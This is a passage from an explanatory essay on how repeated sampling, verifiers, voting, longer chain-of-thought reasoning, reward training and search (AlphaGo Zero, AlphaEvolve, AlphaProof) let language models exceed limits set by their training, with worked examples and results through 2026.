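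Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that for a common family of difficulty distributions, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts shrinks roughly as n^(−α). The exponent α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α is 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Problems with a success rate of zero stay unsolved however many attempts the model makes, so the share of problems solved may level off below 100% even after rising steadily.

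### Choosing with a verifier that makes mistakes

A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a problem is solved whenever at least one of the drawn proofs is valid. Most verifiers are less reliable. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these along with 2% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 answers, it will accept about 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. Drawing a million answers would not change that proportion.

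Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that returns one of the accepted answers at random. After N attempts, the chance that the returned answer is correct is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and a is the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298, which gives these results:

| Attempts | At least one correct answer | Returned answer is correct |
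|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 34% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 34% |

With few attempts, the imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one, because most failures happen when it hasn't accepted any answer yet. After about 100 attempts, it has almost always accepted one, so further attempts hardly help.

Harder problems need better verifiers, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the model's success rate as well as the verifier's error rate. If a verifier accepted every right answer and 0.1% of wrong ones, about 91% of accepted answers would be right when the model succeeded 1 time in 100. If the model succeeded only 1 time in 10,000, about 9% of accepted answers would be right.

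Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit on two sets of short programming problems whose tests miss some errors. They conclude that no number of attempts by a weak model can match a single answer from a sufficiently strong one. When returning a wrong program was penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The coverage results on programming need to be read with care because Brown and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, and an incorrect program can pass. Tests can also reject correct programs. For 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check, the tests rejected at least one solution that the data set listed as correct.

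A verifier's error rate also depends on which model's answers it is checking. Iyengar compared the original tests for a set of programming problems with more thorough tests. The original tests passed about 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to catch because its programs are closer to being right. A developer who switches to a better model therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rate again.

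In mathematics, checking only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that correct answers with wrong reasoning remained however many samples the researchers drew, and were more common on harder benchmarks.

### Choosing by score or by vote

Many tasks have no tests or proof checker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives. Best-of-n uses a learned model to score the answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer, so it works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same.

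With best-of-n, drawing more answers also gives the model more chances to produce a bad answer that the scoring model overrates. How well a scoring model works can depend heavily on the subject. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer scored highest by a system called Weaver gave the right result on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA science questions. Asking a single AI judge to accept or reject each answer did better on GPQA (46–49%).

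Brown and colleagues used voting, a learned score and a combination of the two to choose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems. When the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

For voting, the reason is that more votes make the result more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time:

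| Answers drawn | At least one correct | Majority vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% |

The correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers, as in the experiment with simulated experts.

Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value. With enough votes, accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. They measured this using 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting among about 64 answers raised this to 45%, and further answers added little, while coverage reached 88%. More than half of the model's answers were correct on only 20% of the problems, so over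 half of the problems that voting got right were ones where most individual answers were wrong.

Their second limit, the correlation ceiling, restricts how accurately repeated attempts can measure a model's average score. Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, depending on how hard it is. The formula for votes with overlapping errors applies here too, so any number of answers to one problem is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a benchmark score, 10,000 answers to one problem were therefore worth only about as much as single answers to two different problems. Adding problems makes the score more precise than adding attempts does.

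Voting stalls on a single problem because the model's most common answer is wrong, even if each draw is independent. The correlation ceiling does not explain the stall, because the draws are almost uncorrelated once difficulty is accounted for. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sets of answers to the same problems, the remaining correlation was only about 0.0007, and the model's success rate on each problem barely varied beyond what chance would produce.

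Correlated errors limit the benefit of voting among different models. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Iyengar found a similar overlap among eight judges checking answers to MATH-500. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

More verdicts therefore don't always help. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%, and the system's final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It also raised final accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the system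 chose among 4 answers and by 4.8 points when it chose among 64.

### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between drawing answers and checking them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small trial on problems with known solutions, typically drawing 8 to 64 answers to each. From this it estimates how often each model is right, how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, and how far the mistakes overlap. It then predicts the success rate for each way of dividing the budget and chooses the best.

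On problems outside the trial, SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best division chosen with hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested did at least 2.5 points worse than the best division in some setting. Always using the strongest model, for example, fell about 12 points short of it on MATH. With a small budget, this rule could not draw even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while SPLIT drew three from the 8-billion-parameter version and solved 36% of the problems.

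Checking can reduce accuracy if there is only one answer to check. On a set of software repairs, an agent's single attempt fixed the problem 32.5% of the time. When the system returned the repair only if an AI verifier was at least 50% confident in it, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good repairs and there was no other repair to return. With four or more attempts, a strict check was worthwhile.

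Adding a second model often helps less than expected. Mixing answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B raised accuracy on MATH by 1.6 points, but the gain would have been about 5 points if the two models had failed on unrelated problems. In another set of 500 software repairs, 26 went unsolved by all 175 systems that developers had submitted.

A rule adapted from earlier work did slightly better than SPLIT on one set of programming problems, and some of the tests used a simulated verifier. SPLIT also requires problems with known solutions that resemble the new ones, which makes it hard to use on open research questions.

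### Whether repeated attempts break the bound

Repeated sampling can exceed any limit based on a model's single answers, but the system can still return only answers that the model writes within the stated number of attempts.

A majority vote uses only the model's own probabilities, so it is a form of sharpening at the time of use. On MATH-500, a majority vote over 256 answers raised accuracy from 27% to 45%. A perfect verifier choosing from the same answers could have raised it to 88%, because a verifier adds information that the model's probabilities do not contain, as it does in training.

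This qualifies premise 1. Training data and capacity may determine which answers a model can reach, but the answer a user receives also depends on the number of attempts and the quality of the verifier. If the claim that a model "cannot exceed what its training provides" is about the results it delivers, repeated sampling is a counterexample, because it improves those results after training has ended. A defender can correctly reply that training provided the 1% success rate that sampling relies on, but then the claim is only about which answers the model can reach.

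A model may also be able to reach an answer that no person has found. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so it could not pass with a plausible but invalid argument. GPT-6 Astra solved two, with one attempt at each conjecture and a budget of $300 per attempt, while four other models solved none.

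The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up, and the total rose to five. One of the three additional results disproved a conjecture from 1931, which the model did in two of its four attempts. It proved each of the other two in only one of three attempts. No earlier text contained these solutions, but a model with fixed weights sometimes produced them, and Lean could identify them.

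All the attempts in the same experiment cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the first round. A further 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them. Each of those conjectures received only two to five attempts, so more attempts might still solve some.

Independent attempts also repeat work, because each one starts from the beginning. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared repeated attempts with a single longer one on five previously open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean. The single long attempt averaged a success rate of 82.5% at $138 per problem, while groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. With larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one.

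### How long a ceiling lasts

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how far repeated attempts could take the models of the time. It used FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives these results for GPT-5 on 290 problems:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
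|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Coverage rose by less with each doubling of the number of attempts, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and the model solved none. Pooling all of Epoch's runs from every model brought coverage to 57%, and Epoch estimated that repeating them all indefinitely would not bring it to 70%.

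Epoch AI acknowledged that the experiment could not distinguish a problem the model cannot solve from one it solves very rarely. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it has about an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts. A newer model that got each step right 90% of the time would solve the same problem in about 35% of attempts.

The scores passed the estimated ceiling within a year. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems that the 2025 estimate did not cover.

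Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some problems may have seemed out of reach in 2025 because the question or the answer key was wrong, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable. If the problems had stayed the same, at least 37 points of the 94% would have come from problems that no model solved in any of Epoch AI's 2025 runs.

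The 2025 estimate applied only to that year's models. It did not hold for later ones, but repeated sampling may still have a limit for any given model. It is also unclear what moved the limit, since OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

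## What longer reasoning adds

A longer attempt, unlike a fresh one, can build on what the model has already written. This can change which problems the model can solve at all. That matters for premise 1, in which training has already fixed the model's capacity.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one with 60 always carries out 60 rounds of processing to choose the next token, whether the text so far is "2 + 2 =" or a description of a difficult chess position. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but it can't start until the previous layer has finished.

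Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. Some gates compute AND, OR or NOT, and others output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A problem is in the class TC0 if such circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same as the input gets longer, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that several researchers have proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit, and since the network has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

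Some tasks with long inputs are still in TC0. For example, a shallow circuit can decide whether a list contains an odd number of ones, because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when someone shuffles cards. Suppose five cards start in the order A B C D E:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the 1st and 3rd cards | C B A D E |
| Swap the 3rd and 5th cards | C B E D A |
| Swap the 1st and 2nd cards | B C E D A |
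| Swap the 2nd and 4th cards | B D E C A |

The first card is now B. The same four swaps in reverse order would have put E first. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time, but if it must name the first card immediately, it has to combine all the swaps within its layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on a task of this kind that used rearrangements of five items. Accuracy was about 20% without written steps, no better than guessing among five options. Even networks with few layers could learn the task when they wrote out the steps.

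Li and colleagues proved that if a network stores its numbers at fixed precision, as real models do, one pass can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Tracking five cards is provably outside AC0. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input, the limit is TC0. Researchers widely believe that the card task is outside TC0 too, but when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026, nobody had proved this. Nobody had even proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

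These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they may not restrict a large model much on a real deck of cards. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each round of combining took one layer, 10 layers would in principle be enough for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, although training might never find this method.

Other tasks may have no such shortcut. Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring, where the model squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeats. Researchers conjecture that each step has to wait for the previous one.

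### What written steps add

A model can read the tokens it has already written, so each pass through the network can use the results of earlier ones. A 60-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out 60,000 layer computations in sequence with the same weights.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of intermediate tokens affects what a transformer can compute. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for written reasoning.) If the input has n tokens, the results are roughly these:

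| Reasoning tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Any task that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cards |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 (for n²) | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes a token for each step, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, looks back to the last time the machine was in that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

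Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to circuits. Each token records the output of one gate, so a transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues had already found that written steps help with arithmetic, linear equations and dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

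Merrill and Sabharwal's construction makes a small change to the standard transformer design and uses a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also imitate any Turing machine if they can write as many tokens as they need. The remaining conjecture is that polynomial time contains problems outside TC0. If it did not, one pass could in principle solve everything that a long chain of reasoning can.

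For premise 1, this means a model's capacity depends on how much it writes as well as on its weights. But the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and it didn't in the star puzzle, even though the model could write out its search.

### GPT-2 and school mathematics

In a 2026 experiment, Hugh Zhang trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to reason in steps. It then solved 24% of the school maths word problems in GSM8K. GPT-2's network was therefore large enough to solve a fair number of them, and much of what it had lacked was suitable training.

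A newer model wrote the example solutions that GPT-2 learned from, so this was a form of distillation. The result fits the part of premise 1 about data, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-2 could have learned to solve the problems from a reward alone.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested reward training without example solutions, using copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The copies wrote their own solutions to problems like those in GSM8K, and a verifier checked them. On GSM8K itself, the reward-trained copies did about as well as copies trained on worked solutions and copies given both kinds of training. However, the reward-trained copies may have seen worked solutions in their pretraining text.

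### How reward training makes length useful

Writing more can make a model less accurate if it never corrects itself. Suppose each step of a solution has a 2% chance of introducing an error, and one uncorrected error ruins the answer. The table compares a model that never notices its errors with one that catches and repairs nine out of ten:

| Steps in the solution | Correct without repairs | Correct with repairs |
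|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 14% |

A model that can correct its mistakes as it reasons can attempt problems that are hopeless for a model that can't. Reward training can teach this skill without anyone marking the individual steps. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that DeepSeek-R1's reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the response. The model still learned to explain its steps, go back and correct itself, because attempts with successful corrections earned the reward more often.

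Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights developed long reasoning and self-checking after reward training on only 8,000 maths problems. The model had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text, so it may have occasionally checked its work before reward training made this common.

Long answers also make learning harder. In a correct answer of 100,000 tokens, GRPO gives the decisive idea no more credit than a long false start. The MiniCPM RL Team warns that this can worsen performance late in training, and adds a second network that estimates how much each token contributed. According to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the developers of the model Kimi 1.5 gradually lengthened its reasoning, partly to reduce overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it stops helping.

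Reward training gives the model habits that make extra tokens useful, and with more tokens the model can use those habits more often. *Scaling inference* reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, gained about the same number of points of accuracy on AIME with each tenfold increase in test-time compute.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to work out how much of the progress comes from longer answers by estimating what a reward-trained model would score if it wrote answers as short as its starting model's. On the hardest level of the MATH questions, it would have been only about 6 percentage points ahead of the starting model, and Ord attributes most of the total gain to longer answers. But this calculation counts improvements that reward training made possible as gains from length. The starting model might have gained little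 from writing ten times as much.

Rising costs do not show why models are using more computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons: models may be doing larger tasks, or they may need more computation for the same task. Using $500 of computation on a problem that would take a mathematician a month is still cheap, but a model that needs $500 for a ten-minute exercise is compensating for a lack of skill.

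The timing of progress is also hard to interpret. In November 2026, nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Most of that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Many people credit the later change to coding agents that speed up AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic adopted large-scale reward training for reasoning later. Even if it did, the timing would not separate the effect of the reward from that of the longer answers.

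MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates how far longer reasoning can make up for less training. A developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much computation per answer to get the same score. Models with more training scored higher at every level of computation per answer. Larger models also gained more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones.

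### Reasoning for longer than in training

Reward training usually limits how long the model can work on each task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) centres on the distinction between models that stop improving at about that limit and models that keep improving well beyond it. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training. If it does no better when allowed a million tokens, its gains stop at the training limit. If it keeps improving, it shows what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

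A single unusually long training task would distort this comparison, because a model probably learns little from one task. Tillman therefore sets the training limit, N, so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all the computation in training. He then describes compute extrapolation with two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict:

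actual score = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is the computation spent on a task, and f is a curve fitted to the model's scores at budgets below N. Extra computation is as useful as before if p is 1, and useless if p is 0.

In this invented example, tokens stand in for computation, N is 100,000 tokens, and the earlier trend adds 10 points for each tenfold increase:

| Tokens per task | Score predicted by the trend | Actual score | Slope |
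|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 million | 60% | 55% | 0.50 |
| 2 million | 63% | 56% | 0.46 |
| 10 million | 70% | 56% | 0.30 |

The score stops rising at 2 million tokens, so the ceiling is 20.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost no compute extrapolation. He believes developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can more easily check its progress. After 300,000 tokens of work on a proof, for example, a model can check whether it has established a useful intermediate result, but it is harder to tell whether the tenth revision of a short story is better than the ninth. Tillman expects better handling of long texts and teams of agents to raise the ceiling further, and thinks some methods may have no ceiling.

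The main gap in the evidence is that AI companies don't publish how much computation they spend per task in training. If a company multiplies that amount by ten, its next model may improve over a much longer stretch of reasoning without exceeding the computation it used per task in training. People outside the company can't distinguish this from a model that keeps improving when it reasons for longer than it did in training.

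Many standard tests also limit how much computation an agent can use, so they may miss improvement that would come with more. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that allowing agents more computation changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

MIRI found that performance levelled off after some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. This suggests that ceilings exist, but without knowing the training budgets, nobody outside the companies can say whether the models levelled off at those budgets or far above them.

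Compute extrapolation, in which a model succeeds by doing more work on a task than training ever rewarded, would be a problem for the claim that a model cannot exceed what its training provides. A defender of the claim could reply that the model learned the necessary habits in training and only used them for longer. That is true, but a method learned from small examples can solve much larger problems. Someone who has practised long division on four-digit numbers can divide a forty-digit number with enough paper.

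### The mathematics results of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers on open mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers formed 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

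Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days later:

| | Share of the 372 results | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions | 63% | 234 |
| Solutions of special cases | 27% | 100 |
| Results with a complete proof in Lean | 42% | 156 |
| Counterexamples | 21% | 78 |

By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They very roughly estimate that a typical result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

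The model produced a result on about 9% of the problems and a complete solution to about 6%. The three-hour average covers only the published results, so it excludes the time spent on failed attempts. If the model also spent three hours on each problem where it produced no result, it spent about 32 hours per result.

The results are strong evidence that a model can do more than repeat what people have written. These were open problems, so the model could not have copied the solutions from its training data. The low share of counterexamples also makes it unlikely that the model succeeded mainly by searching through large numbers of cases. Most results came from a single agent, so they did not depend on generating thousands of answers to get one that was right.

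One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved at the time, says that all the zeros in question have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a sliver at the edge of the region where zeros might lie. Lean has checked the 199-page proof.

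The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A defender of premise 1 could therefore say that the data already contained the ingredients, as it did when a small model combined facts from two simulated experts. But people had those ingredients too and had not managed to combine them. The proof still had to be found, and here that happened after training.

The release does not show how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning. To measure that, OpenAI would need to test this model and an older one on the same problems, each with a short and a long time limit, but it published only one of these four results. Suppose the older model solved 1% in three hours, while the new model solved 2% in three minutes and 9% in three hours. Most of the gain would then come from combining the new training with longer reasoning, and it would make little sense to credit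 either alone.

The release also does not establish compute extrapolation, since three hours may be well within the time the model had for each task in training. The zeta function result is more promising evidence, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computation. But without the training budget, nobody can calculate a slope or ceiling for it either.

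It is also unclear how the model used its time. OpenAI published the prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. A summary cannot show how often the model changed course, or whether it found the main idea early and spent the remaining hours checking details. If it did find the idea early, a shorter time limit might have produced the same idea with a less reliable proof.

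### When more reasoning does not help

Most of the 4,000 problems remained unsolved. The model may have needed more time, or it may have been repeating approaches that could never work. An earlier OpenAI model reached a similar limit on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers credit much of their success to letting the model reason for hours instead of seconds. But on the hardest problem, the model reported that it could not find a solution, which was still more useful than a plausible but false proof.

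Extra reasoning can also be too short to matter. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem that a transformer could solve with a logarithmic number of reasoning steps but not without them. For an input of a thousand tokens, that number is about ten. They also warned in 2023 that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical. For the same input, a quadratic number of steps would be a million tokens, which is now within the estimated cost of a typical OpenAI result. A cubic number would be a billion tokens, which would cost about $50,000 to $100,000 at the same price per token.

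The experiment that inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule showed that extra words do not help by themselves. Reasoning also cannot replace missing observations, such as the results of a drug trial.

Some mathematical problems also can't be solved by any amount of reasoning. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no single procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. One of OpenAI's new papers extends this result to solutions in fractions. A transformer with unlimited written steps can compute the same things as a Turing machine, so no training can give it such a procedure.

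## Search that learns from its own attempts

A model's weights stay the same however long it reasons about a problem, and a new attempt usually starts without anything learned from earlier ones. Some systems instead repeatedly propose solutions, check them, keep the best, and use those to guide or retrain whatever proposes the next ones. Later rounds can build on results that were out of reach in the first, which makes this the clearest way past the limits of earlier training.

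### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Google DeepMind (2017) described its program AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher". The program started with random weights and learned Go only by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates how likely the player is to win.

The program does not simply play the most probable move. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, it first looks ahead with a tree search:

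1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play. At each step it picks the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
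3. The program updates the average value of every move along the line.
4. After 1,600 of these passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 20%, but the opponent can answer A by capturing several stones. The early passes mostly follow A and reach positions where the stones are gone. The network gives those positions low values, so A's average value falls and the search shifts towards B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 passes, the program will usually play B.

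The searched move is usually better because the network only has to rate the position reached a few moves later as bad, without predicting the capture.

Training then teaches the network to choose such moves without searching. After each game, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's value for a position, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of passes the search gave it. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) In the example, B's probability would move from 20% towards 75%. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can find still better moves.

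Search eases the difficulty in premise 2, that a reward can act only on what the model already produces. The network alone might almost never play the best move in a hard position, but if the search finds it, the move becomes training data. The network's probabilities still matter, because the search does little exploration of moves to which the network assigns a very low probability.

A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier Go programs, with five seconds per move:

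| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also used human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search therefore added 2,130 points. If the usual rating formula held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But even without looking ahead, the network had learned enough to come close to AlphaGo Fan, which did use search.

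Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search can replace training in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method, then varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512.

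On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed at test time about fifteenfold. If one network needed to search 300 positions, a network with ten times the training could search only 20. Another tenfold increase in training would make search almost unnecessary.

Jones had expected to need much less computation at test time than this. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. A developer also trains the network once but has to run the search at every move. MIRI estimates a similar ratio for language models, where cutting training to a tenth requires about 25 times as much computation per answer.

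For a given network, playing strength rose with the size of the search and then levelled off. AlphaGo Zero avoided that plateau during training because its network kept changing.

### Evolving programs with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs. A person supplies a starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator that scores each program. The system then puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, asks a model for an improved version, and runs the result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system returns only top-ranked, correct programs to its database of programs, which it also tries to keep varied.

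AlphaEvolve can improve a program that searches for solutions, as well as one that is itself a solution. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it mostly developed programs that search for mathematical objects. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, designs the search strategy, and an ordinary computer can then run that strategy many times using little compute.

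*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all this happens without any training on the problem. The model's weights stay fixed while the prompts improve, and better prompts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a record-breaking program requires ten improvements in a row, and the model finds each one in 1% of attempts. The chance of making all ten in a single attempt is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the system saves each improvement and continues from there, each takes 100 attempts on average, so all ten take about 1,000.

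This works only if the score rises with each improvement. If the evaluator gave credit only for the finished program, the system would have no basis for choosing which early attempts to save.

### Practising on easier versions of a problem

AlphaProof applies the AlphaGo Zero method to proving theorems and adds training at test time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its search as a kind of game in which each move is a command that advances a proof in Lean. The network generates candidate commands and estimates how many more the proof needs.

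In its main training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems written in ordinary language. Mistranslated problems were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them too. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps. Networks from earlier in training could not reach that level even with far more search.

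When search fails on a problem, AlphaProof generates a large number of variants of it, such as simplifications and generalisations. It trains on these with the same algorithm, then applies what it has learned to the original. Easier variants can supply the successes that the hard problem does not. These are the shares of problems it solved, with computation measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip:

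| Method | Average computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
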